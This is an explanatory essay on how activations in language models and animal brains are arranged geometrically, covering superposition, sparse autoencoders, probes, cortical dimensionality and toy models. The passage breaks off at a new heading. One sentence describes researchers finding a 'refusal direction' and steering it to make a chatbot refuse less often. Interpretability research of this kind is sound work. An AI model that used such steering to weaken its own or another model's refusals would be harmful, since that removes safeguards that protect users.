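# Why the geometry of neural network representations resists simple descriptions

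## Activations, directions and what a geometric hypothesis claims

Each layer of an artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The list that a layer produces for one input is called an *activation vector*. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper and three mark a point in a room, 2,048 numbers mark a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but lengths, angles and straight lines obey the same formulas there as on paper. Researchers can therefore ask what shape the points make, such as whether the points for all texts that mention dogs lie off to one side, or whether the points for the twelve months lie on a ring.

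Most people who ask about the geometry of representations work in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers inside a network, so there is no documentation of what a given activation vector means. A simple geometry would help researchers work this out. They have therefore proposed geometric hypotheses, such as that a concept is a direction, that a category fills a polytope (a region with flat faces, the many-dimensional relative of a polygon), or that the months form a circle. In thousands of dimensions, such hypotheses are fairly easy to confirm by accident.

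### The vectors inside a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token. This running vector is the *residual stream*. It starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that the model stores for that token. Each layer then makes two additions. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each token's vector separately. Neither overwrites what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer L as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

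stream after layer L = embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Their paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, established this way of looking at transformers.

An MLP block multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. One common choice of function, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The numbers between the two multiplications are the *neurons*, and there are typically four for every dimension of the stream. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions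 by a hundred to one. Some sharing of space therefore looks hard to avoid.

The dot product connects all this to geometry. It multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so the dot product of (3, 1) and (2, −1) is 6 − 1 = 5. It also equals the product of the two lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. For given lengths, it is therefore largest when the vectors point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. Every neuron starts by taking the dot product of the stream with its own list of weights. A researcher who measures how far an activation vector extends along some direction is using the same operation.

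The axes of an activation space matter in some parts of a network but not in others. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which sets the neuron axes apart from all other directions. The residual stream has no such operation, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get the same outputs. It therefore makes little sense to ask what a single entry of the residual stream means, though it can make sense to ask what a single neuron responds to.

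### Features as directions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The *linear representation hypothesis* says that each feature is a fixed direction in activation space and that activations are sums of such directions. As an equation:

h(x) ≈ f₁(x) w₁ + f₂(x) w₂ + … + f_m(x) w_m

Here x is the input and h(x) is its activation vector. The vector wᵢ is the direction of feature i, which is the same for every input, and fᵢ(x) is a single number, the strength of feature i in x.

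In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) apply the hypothesis of linearity only to the step from feature values to the activation vector. Their standard example comes from older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". The network as a whole can still be nonlinear. For example, whether a text is in French depends on its letters in a complicated way, and a network may need many nonlinear layers to work it out.

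Still, the equation imposes three substantial conditions. The feature "French" must contribute the same vector in a recipe as in a contract. Doubling a feature's strength must lengthen its contribution without changing its direction. And a single number must be enough to describe each feature, which would not be true of months arranged in a ring. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that counterexamples have refuted this last condition and that newer statements of the hypothesis omit it. Omitting it protects the hypothesis from those counterexamples but also makes it harder to refute.

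The hypothesis also has a weak version, in which some concepts are directions, and a strong version, in which all of them are. The weak version is well supported, because researchers have found usable directions for many concepts. Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models. Researchers still dispute how much of a network the equation fails to describe, and whether that part matters.

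Storing a feature along a direction and reading it along a direction are separate claims, although much of the literature runs them together. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, pull them apart. Suppose that someone reads feature i by taking the dot product of h with a readout vector bᵢ. Putting the sum from the hypothesis in place of h gives

bᵢ · h = fᵢ (bᵢ · wᵢ) + the sum over all other features j of fⱼ (bᵢ · wⱼ)

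The term with fᵢ is the signal. Everything after it is *interference*, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with the readout. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". To add numbers to their example, suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 then has the activation vector (5, 3). Reading "cat" along its own direction gives 5, of which 3 is interference. Reading it with (1, −1), which is perpendicular to "happy", gives 2, the correct strength. So the vector that best detects a feature can differ from the vector that the feature adds, and finding one does not necessarily give a researcher the other.

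### Distributed codes, polysemantic neurons and superposition

These terms are easy to confuse because they all describe neurons that have more than one role. The broadest is *distributed code*, in which many neurons together represent each item and each neuron helps represent many items.

A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several apparently unrelated things. The term describes an observation about a single neuron, and whether the things it responds to seem unrelated can depend on what the observer knows. For example, the activation of a neuron that tracked the entropy of a gas would rise when the gas warmed up and also when two gases mixed at a constant temperature. An observer who had never studied thermodynamics would call the neuron polysemantic because they wouldn't know that both changes increase entropy.

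*Superposition* is the claim that a layer as a whole stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) classes it as a subtype of distributed representation. If a layer holds more features than neurons, some neurons have to serve several features, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows with an example of just two features.

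A layer might have two neurons and two features, say "French" and "dogs", with one neuron for each feature. We then rotate both feature directions by 45 degrees.

| Input | Neurons 1 and 2 before the rotation | Neurons 1 and 2 after the rotation |
|---|---|---|
| French, no dogs | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Dogs, not French | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| French and dogs | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

After the rotation, neuron 2 responds to both French text and dogs, so anyone inspecting it alone would call it polysemantic. But the layer has lost no information, because the two feature directions are still perpendicular and the dot product with (0.71, 0.71) gives the value of "French" for each of the three inputs (1, 0 and 1). The layer represents two features in two dimensions without interference, so there is no superposition, and rotating back restores the clean neurons. With five features in the same plane,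 no rotation could produce clean neurons for all of them, because a plane has only two mutually perpendicular directions.

In a real MLP, a ReLU after the rotation would cut −0.71 to zero, and dogs at strength 2 would then look the same as French and dogs together at strength 1. This favors keeping features on the neuron axes when the network needs to distinguish the two cases. But that pressure is not always decisive. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own. Polysemantic neurons are therefore evidence that features and neurons do not line up, but they don't show whether the features outnumber the dimensions.

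### Random directions are almost perpendicular

Superposition is worthwhile only if the directions it uses don't have to overlap much. In high dimensions they don't, as a short calculation shows. *Vision Hopfield Memory Networks for Image Recognition* (2026), a paper on an unrelated subject, sets out the symmetry argument behind this calculation.

If two vectors u and v of length 1 each point in a random direction in n dimensions, their dot product averages 0. The dot product is u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ. Flipping the sign of u₁ flips the sign of u₁v₁ and gives a vector that was just as likely, so u₁v₁ averages 0. The same is true of every other term, and therefore of the sum.

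The spread of the dot product follows from the vectors' length. The squares of the entries of u add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/n. The same holds for v. Since u and v are independent, the square of u₁v₁ averages 1/n times 1/n, or 1/n². Squaring the whole sum also produces cross terms such as u₁v₁u₂v₂, which average 0 by another sign flip. The remaining n terms average 1/n² each, so the variance is 1/n and the standard deviation is 1/√n.

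The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√n. In three dimensions this is 0.58, so random directions often overlap substantially. For n = 2048 it is about 0.022. Since the dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, about two-thirds of random pairs in 2048 dimensions are within 1.3 degrees of a right angle. More than 99.7 per cent of pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero, between −0.066 and 0.066. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses this limit as its threshold for a similarity that chance does not explain.

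The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) illustrates the same fact with a high-dimensional ball. Whichever direction is taken as the north pole, nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to the equator, in directions nearly perpendicular to the pole. By the book's bound, in a ball of radius 1 in 2,048 dimensions, less than 0.04 per cent of the volume is more than 0.1 from the equatorial plane.

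Small overlaps add up. Suppose a hundred other features are active at strength 1, each along its own random direction. Their combined interference with one readout has a standard deviation of √(100/2048), or about 0.22, which is not negligible next to a signal of 1. Superposition causes little interference when few features are active at once.

### Probes, principal components and sparse autoencoders

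To test whether activations carry a concept, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small and typically linear model that predicts a named property from activation vectors. They collect labelled examples, such as French and not French, and fit a readout vector and an offset so that the dot product separates the two groups. High accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether later layers use it.

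*Principal components*, which can be computed without labels, are the orthogonal directions along which a set of vectors varies most, in descending order. Plotting the vectors along the top two or three reduces thousands of dimensions to a picture, and researchers first saw many of the shapes they report in such pictures. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the method cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions. It therefore cannot list all the features if they are in superposition.

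This limit is the main reason for the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation vector h, multiplies it by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function such as a ReLU. The result is a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its entry in z:

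rebuilt h = z₁ d₁ + z₂ d₂ + … + z_M d_M

The directions d₁ to d_M form the dictionary, and M may be eight times the number of dimensions of h, which gives 16,384 directions for a vector with 2,048 entries. Training in the standard design minimises the squared distance between h and its rebuilt version, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the entries in z. The penalty pushes most entries to zero. If the directions could have any length, training would also reduce the penalty by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening every direction to compensate, which would leave the output unchanged. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at 1. Another design, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

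After training, a person or a language model looks at the texts on which a given entry is most active and proposes a label for it. The decoder's formula has the same form as the linear representation hypothesis, with the added requirement that few terms be active at once. An SAE always returns a list of directions, never a circle or a polytope, which affects what it can recover from curved structure ("What sparse autoencoders recover from curved structure").

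### Three tests for a proposed shape

Unexplained variance is a common measure of how well a proposed shape fits a set of activation vectors. It is the average squared distance between the vectors and their reconstructions from the shape, divided by the average squared distance between the vectors and their mean. A value of 0 means a perfect fit, and 1 means the shape does no better than guessing the mean for every vector. Activations for the months can form a ring in a plane that holds only a few per cent of the total variance, so the ring may be real even though it leaves most of the variance unexplained.

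**Does it beat a random baseline?** In high dimensions, it is easy to get a good fit even when there is no real structure to find. *Mathematics of Data Science* describes someone who has five pictures of cars and five of bicycles and keeps adding measurements until a flat boundary separates them. A boundary eventually will, but it may be useless on the next picture. In 2,048 dimensions, a flat boundary can split almost any set of 2,049 points into any two groups, even groups chosen at random. A random baseline runs the same analysis on random words, weights or directions to see what appears without any learned structure. For probes, Barez and colleagues recommend Hewitt and Liang's version, which trains the probe a second time on random labels and subtracts that accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If a probe scores 95 per cent on the real labels and 90 on the random ones, its high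 score is little evidence of learned structure.

Whether a cosine similarity counts as high can depend on the baseline. Random vectors, whose cosines have a standard deviation of 0.022, are a weak baseline because real activations are not spread evenly in all directions. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) measured the input embeddings of several language models and found that tokens in almost all of them were a good deal more similar to one another than random vectors would be. Two related words may therefore have a cosine of 0.2, nine standard deviations above the average for random vectors, and still be no closer than two words picked at random from the vocabulary. It is usually fairer to compare them with other vectors from the same model.

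**Does changing it change the network's behaviour as predicted?** A shape can be real and far from random but still play no part in what the network does. Researchers test for such a role by intervening on the activations. In an *ablation* they remove a component or a subspace; for a single direction w of length 1, they replace h with h − (h · w) w, which leaves nothing along w. In steering they add a multiple of a direction, and in patching they copy part of the activation from one input into the run on another. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues intervened on refusal, where a chatbot turns down harmful requests. They took the average activation on prompts that the model refused, subtracted the average on prompts that it answered, and used the resulting direction to make refusals more or less likely.

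The words "as predicted" make this a test of geometry. Almost any large enough change to an activation will affect the network's output somehow, so the hypothesis has to predict the specific effect beforehand, and a change of the same size in a random direction should not produce it. For example, if the weekdays lie on a circle, rotating the activation by a seventh of the circle should move the answer forward by one day.

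Interventions can mislead whether or not they have an effect. An ablation may change nothing because the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. If steering works, the direction may be one of several that would have worked, as Barez and colleagues point out about refusal. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. The lowest level covers claims that some decoder does better than a guess made without the activations, and the highest covers claims that an account of the features correctly predicts the effects of changes that weren't used to fit it. A well-fitting shape with a sound baseline supports claims near the bottom of this scale, and a successful intervention supports claims at the fifth level.

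## Mixed responses and high-dimensional activity in animal brains

Neuroscientists encountered neurons that play several roles long before interpretability researchers did. Traditionally, they described a neuron by its tuning curve, which plots its firing rate against one property of the stimulus, such as the angle of an edge. This worked well for many neurons in the early visual system but badly in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and working memory, where a neuron's firing may depend on the task, the object in view and the object shown before it. Once laboratories could record hundreds of neurons, many researchers began studying whole populations. They treat the neurons' firing rates at each moment as an activation vector and study the shapes these vectors form. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) reviews this field, which applies the same tools to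 brains and artificial networks.

### Prefrontal neurons that respond to combinations

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, asked whether such mixed responses help the animal. They analysed 237 prefrontal neurons from monkeys doing a memory task. On each trial a monkey saw two objects in turn and had to remember both, in order. In recognition trials it then watched a second sequence and reported whether the two sequences matched. In recall trials it saw three objects and had to look at the original two in the right order. Twelve possible sequences and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

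Many of the neurons responded to mixtures of these variables, a property that neuroscientists call *mixed selectivity*. (Neurons in language models often look similarly disordered; see "Whether single neurons in language models can be read directly".) The mixing is linear if the effects of the variables add up, and nonlinear if the response to a combination differs from that sum. Only nonlinear mixing lets a linear readout solve more tasks, as a problem with four points shows.

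Suppose a is 1 in recall trials and 0 in recognition trials, and b is 1 if the first object was a flower and 0 otherwise. Neuron 1 fires at rate a and neuron 2 at rate b. A downstream neuron should respond when exactly one of a and b is 1, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). A linear readout computes the sum w₁a + w₂b and compares it with a threshold. The sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to w₁ + w₂, as do the sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no weights can put the first two sums above the threshold and the other two below it.

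A third neuron that fires at rate a + b would not help, because the readout could already form that sum for itself. A neuron that fires only when both variables are 1 does help:

| a (neuron 1) | b (neuron 2) | a × b (neuron 3) | Readout: a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With two neurons, the four conditions are the corners of a square. The third neuron lifts one corner out of the plane, and a flat boundary can then separate any subset of the points from the rest. A linear readout of the first two neurons can produce 14 of the 16 ways to assign "respond" or "don't respond" to four conditions, and adding the third neuron makes all 16 possible.

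Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimensionality of neural activity from the number of ways a linear readout could sort their 24 task conditions into two classes. There are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible assignments of conditions to classes, and the number that a linear readout can carry out grows exponentially with dimensionality. The estimated dimensionality of the recorded activity was close to the maximum that 24 conditions permit. Neurons that each specialised in one variable would have supported far fewer assignments. The researchers could still decode each aspect of the task after artificially removing every neuron's selectivity for it, because a neuron can fire equally often in recall and recognition trials on average and still distinguish them for a particular pair of objects.

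On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality fell and the nonlinear part of the mixing weakened. The identities of the objects were still decodable, so the monkeys' neurons had not simply lost the memory. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice performing an XOR task, where the correct turn depended on the combination of a remembered cue and a current one. After identical cues, each cell in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, carried 86 per cent less XOR information when the mice turned the wrong way than when they turned the right way. The mice finished the error trials about as quickly as the others, so they had probably not just stopped paying attention.

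These results make it hard to dismiss mixed responses as noise or as the result of the experimenter's poor choice of variables. Still, both comparisons are correlational. Nobody removed the nonlinear mixing to see whether performance would drop, so some other fault could have caused both the errors and the loss of dimensions.

High dimensionality can also make generalization harder. If every combination of task and object had its own unrelated pattern of activity, a readout trained to tell recall from recognition with one object would perform at chance with another. Chung and Abbott describe recordings from the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus in which the patterns for different contexts run roughly parallel, so a boundary learned in one context carries over to another after a shift or rotation. A population with a largely additive code can keep some of this generalization while having enough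 nonlinear mixing to make further tasks solvable.

### Ten thousand neurons in the mouse visual cortex

In an experiment with 24 conditions, a population's measured responses can span at most 24 dimensions, however rich its code is. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) raised this limit in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* by showing awake mice about 2,800 natural images, each twice, while recording about 10,000 neurons at once in the primary visual cortex.

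The repeats were needed because neurons respond differently each time an image is shown, and this random variation can fill thousands of dimensions by itself. The researchers used a method they call cross-validated principal component analysis (cvPCA), which finds principal components from the responses and measures how strongly the two repeats agree along each one. Variation unrelated to the image differs between repeats, so it averages out.

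The variance of the nth component fell off roughly as 1/n, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first, and the hundredth had about a hundredth. This is a power law, meaning that variance is proportional to n^(−α) for some exponent α, and here α is about 1. There is no component after which the rest become negligible. The 1/n decay persisted when the researchers removed the power-law structure that natural images have, so that structure alone does not explain the decay.

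In their explanation, uncorrelated responses, with variance spread evenly over many components, can carry the most information. But a code should also be smooth, meaning similar images produce similar activity, which limits how slowly the variance can decay from one component to the next.

A simplified case shows where the limit comes from. Let the stimulus be an angle θ, and let the nth component of the response vary as cos(nθ), with variance n^(−α). Later components oscillate faster, so a small change in θ changes the nth component by an amount proportional to n, relative to its size. Its contribution to the squared change in activity is proportional to n² × n^(−α). The sum of these contributions over all components is finite only if α is greater than 3. When α is 3 or less, the fine components dominate, and a barely visible rotation can change the activity drastically.

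If the stimulus varies in d ways instead of one, about k^d components oscillate at frequency k or lower. The nth component therefore has a frequency of about n^(1/d), and the condition becomes

α > 1 + 2/d

Natural images vary in a great many ways, so their limit is just above 1. The measured exponent was about 1, which suggested that the visual cortex spreads its variance about as widely as a smooth code allows. The formula also predicts faster decay for simpler sets of images, which Stringer and colleagues observed.

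Later work has weakened the claim that the cortex sits exactly at this limit. Pospisil and Pillow (2024) showed in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* that cvPCA is biased. Noise tilts the estimated components away from the true directions of the signal, so cvPCA assigns variance to the wrong components. In simulated data with a known exponent, its estimates of the exponent were too low. Their own method does not estimate components. It estimates averages of powers of the variances, which noise does not bias, and then fits a spectrum to them.

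The method gave a power law with a bend for the original recordings, with an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 after that. The later decay is steep enough for a smooth code but about 20 per cent steeper than the supposed optimum, so the smoothness argument may still set a minimum rate of decay without explaining the spectrum.

Whether the code looks simpler in Pospisil and Pillow's reanalysis depends on the measure. In the reanalysis, 357 components capture 75 per cent of the variance, against 902 for a pure 1/n law. Another common measure, the participation ratio, is the square of the sum of the variances divided by the sum of their squares. It equals k when k components share the variance equally, and it gives most weight to the largest components. By this measure, dimensionality is 1.68 times the value for the 1/n law, because the first ten components are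 more equal than that law predicts. The two measures can also differ widely for the same spectrum. A 1/n law over 10,000 components has a participation ratio of only about 58.

Pospisil and Pillow's fit and a 1/n law over 10,000 components both put about 30 per cent of the stimulus-related variance in the first ten components. A plot of the top two or three components, or even the top ten, therefore leaves out most of that variance. It is less clear how much of the remainder the mouse uses, since variance is a poor guide to importance.

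The leading components are still useful. The journal version, *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* (2025), reports that models of the visual cortex predict these components more than 25 per cent better than they predict single neurons. In the preprint, the first ten components had on average 7.7 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a typical neuron.

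In simulations, *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling* found the new estimator generally robust but less stable when its starting guesses were far from the true values. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* found an exponent near 1 in monkeys, but it used data from 166 neurons and the same cvPCA method that Pospisil and Pillow criticise. In people, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found a power law across nearly four orders of magnitude of components, but it used brain scans, in which each measurement pools a great many neurons. The broad finding of a long tail seems more reliable than any particular exponent.

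### Why activity in simple tasks looks low-dimensional

Much of neuroscience had instead found low-dimensional activity. When a monkey reaches for a target, the firing of neurons in its motor cortex traces a path that mostly stays within a few dimensions. Neuroscientists call such a structure a *neural manifold*, a term they often use loosely for anything from a flat subspace to a cloud of points. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 20 experiments on insects, rodents and monkeys. Far fewer dimensions than neurons captured much of the variance in activity, for example 12 dimensions for 993 recorded units and 3 for 300.

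These low-dimensional pictures have been informative. A system that generates its own activity cannot leave the same state in two different ways, so its path should not cross itself. Chung and Abbott describe a test of this in monkeys turning a pedal, where paths in the motor cortex stayed much further from crossing than paths in the sensory cortex or the muscles. This supports the view that the motor cortex generates the movement. Perich, Narain and Gallego (2025), in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, go further and treat manifolds as real biological entities, the collective states that a circuit's wiring and the animal's behaviour permit.

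The difficulty is that a simple task would produce low dimensionality in almost any circuit. Gao and colleagues make this precise. A reach lasts a time T, and the population needs a time τ before its activity changes appreciably. The path can therefore turn into a new dimension only so often, and they prove an upper limit on the number of dimensions of

√(2/π) × T/τ

For a reach of 600 milliseconds and a τ of 100 milliseconds, the limit is 4.8. The formula does not include the number of neurons, so a recording of a million neurons during the same reach, averaged over trials, would still show fewer than five dimensions. More reach directions raise the limit, by an amount that depends on how quickly activity changes with the angle. Gao and colleagues confirmed the theory's predictions in recordings from reaching monkeys. *How the brain might work* (2017) draws the harsher conclusion that the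 low-dimensional signals may be an artifact of overly simple tasks.

The mouse recordings show the same effect within one brain region. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* reports that the activity Stringer and colleagues recorded had about 30 linear dimensions when the mice saw 32 images and about a thousand when they saw 2,800. Perich (2026) points out in *Dimensionality* that motor cortex activity similarly has more dimensions across a broad range of movements than during simple reaching.

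A random baseline further weakens the case for special wiring. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026) models a population of neurons connected with random strengths, given constant random inputs and measured for a limited time, as in an experiment. The model's dimensionality was consistent with recordings from the primate motor cortex. This doesn't mean that the motor cortex is wired at random, because when recordings are only about ten times as long as the activity's own timescale, the predicted dimensionality is low for many different networks, and measuring it hardly distinguishes them. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing how the cloud of activity is oriented under different inputs, which is more sensitive to the wiring.

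Low-dimensional activity is also compatible with mixed selectivity. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) describes model networks with very simple connectivity that solve a task in which the context determines which evidence is relevant. Their single neurons respond to varied mixtures of variables, but their overall activity has few dimensions. Mixed responses in single neurons therefore do not prove that a code is high-dimensional, so Rigotti and colleagues needed their separate count to establish high dimensionality.

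Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "dimension" means. Principal components measure the *embedding dimension*, the number of straight axes needed to hold the activity. The *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface, and on a curved surface it can be much smaller. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, show how tuning affects the difference between the two. If two neurons' responses to an angle follow a sine and a cosine, their activity traces a circle, which fits in a plane. If many neurons each respond to only a narrow range of angles, the activity still forms a closed loop with one intrinsic dimension, but the loop bends through many embedding dimensions. Place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, have similarly narrow tuning, as do some features in a language model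 ("How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters along a curve").

Perich gives the example of grid cells in rats, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as the animal moves around. Principal component analysis describes the activity of hundreds of these cells in about six dimensions. A nonlinear method shows that, within those dimensions, the activity lies on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where two coordinates are enough to specify any point.

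## Small networks that store more features than they have dimensions

Nobody has a list of the features that a mouse's visual cortex represents, so researchers cannot tell from recordings whether those features outnumber the dimensions of the activity. In a small artificial network, researchers can choose the features and then see how the trained network arranges them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues did this with a network defined by two short equations.

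### The network and its data

The input x is a list of m numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. The features are independent of one another. The network has to squeeze x into an activation vector h with only n entries, where n is smaller than m, and then rebuild x from h:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

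Each feature i has its own column wᵢ in W, which is the direction the feature adds to h. The transpose Wᵀ reads feature i by taking the dot product of h with wᵢ. The vector b adds an offset to each readout before the ReLU. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared errors (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², each weighted by an importance that the researchers assign to the feature.

Without the ReLU, the network can do no better than principal component analysis. It stores only as many features as it has dimensions, giving the most important ones perpendicular directions and dropping the rest. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all the features were always active, the network kept only the top five, with or without the ReLU. As the features became rarer, the network with the ReLU began to store extra ones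 along overlapping directions. The most important features were the last to share dimensions.

Suppose only feature j is active. For any other feature i, the readout before the ReLU is xⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ) + bᵢ, and the correct output is 0. If the dot product is negative, the ReLU removes the error. If it is slightly positive, a negative offset bᵢ can bring the sum below zero, though this makes the readout somewhat less accurate when feature i is active. Well-placed directions therefore cause little error when only one feature is active. Most of the error comes from inputs with several active features, which are very uncommon when each feature is rare.

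### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be worked out by hand. Shi and colleagues simplify the features to on or off, so that f₁ and f₂ are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. The network has a single dimension and stores the features in opposite directions:

h = f₁ − f₂

| f₁ | f₂ | Probability | h | Estimate of f₁: ReLU(h) | Estimate of f₂: ReLU(−h) |
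|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU readout is right in the first three rows and wrong about both features in the last, so its mean squared error for each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p). The share of that variance that the readout explains is therefore

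1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 89 per cent for p = 0.1 and 99 per cent for p = 0.01, and approaches 100 per cent as the features become rarer.

A linear readout has to estimate f₁ as a multiple of h plus a constant. The most variance it can explain is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Since f₂ is independent of f₁, the covariance of f₁ and h is p(1 − p), and the variance of h is the sum of the two features' variances, 2p(1 − p). The squared correlation is

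[p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p) × 2p(1 − p)] = 1/2

The p cancels, so the best linear readout explains half the variance however rare the features are. The other half of the variation in h comes from f₂, so a linear readout gives a lower estimate of f₁ when f₂ is active than when neither feature is, whereas the ReLU gives zero in both cases. Someone who trained a linear probe on this network and got a score of 0.5 might conclude that the network had lost half the information about f₁, although applying a ReLU would recover nearly all of it.

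Instead of sharing the dimension, the network could store only f₁ and always output the average, p, for f₂, which gives a total error of p(1 − p). Sharing gives a total error of 2p², which is smaller only if p is below 1/3. The best arrangement switches abruptly at that value.

Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of switch in trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature, and compared the results with the calculated losses of three arrangements: keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions. The loss curves cross, so the best arrangement changes suddenly, which physicists would call a first-order phase change. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath calculated the losses exactly for a network without offsets and found a fourth arrangement, in which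 the network may give both features the same direction and store something like their sum when both are common and important.

### Digons, triangles and pentagons

With more dimensions, the features have more ways to share. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important and equally rare features in 30 dimensions, and measured how much room each feature had by its *dimensionality*:

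Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / (the sum over all features j of (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²)

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has dimensionality 1. In a pair of opposite directions, which the paper calls a digon, each feature has dimensionality 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another have dot products of −1/2, so each feature has dimensionality 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

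As the researchers varied the sparsity, the dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, each of which belonged to a shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Digon | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The networks divided their 30 dimensions into small perpendicular subspaces and arranged the features in each subspace into one of these shapes. Features in different subspaces do not interfere with each other. Many of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. If all the feature vectors have the same length and inputs rarely contain more than one active feature, minimising interference is a similar problem of spreading points over a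 sphere.

In the triangle, every overlap is negative, so the ReLU recovers any single active feature exactly. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and h is zero, just as it is when nothing is active, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart. The pentagon fits two more features into the same plane, but neighbouring directions are only 72 degrees apart and have a positive dot product of 0.31. The network needs a negative offset to suppress this overlap, and it lengthens the directions to compensate.

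Small changes in the data can destroy a shape. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the other four moved into its space. Once that feature was rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two digons and the network stopped representing the fifth feature. The geometry seemed to them "too elegant to be true", and they suspected that some of it was peculiar to their model. Later variants, which Shi and colleagues review, support that suspicion. A version with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block of shared dimensions instead of the ReLU network's small polytopes, and correlated features can produce clusters and rings. A shape in a trained network may therefore reflect the statistics of the data and the training objective as much as the concept it seems to depict.

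### Ten thousand features

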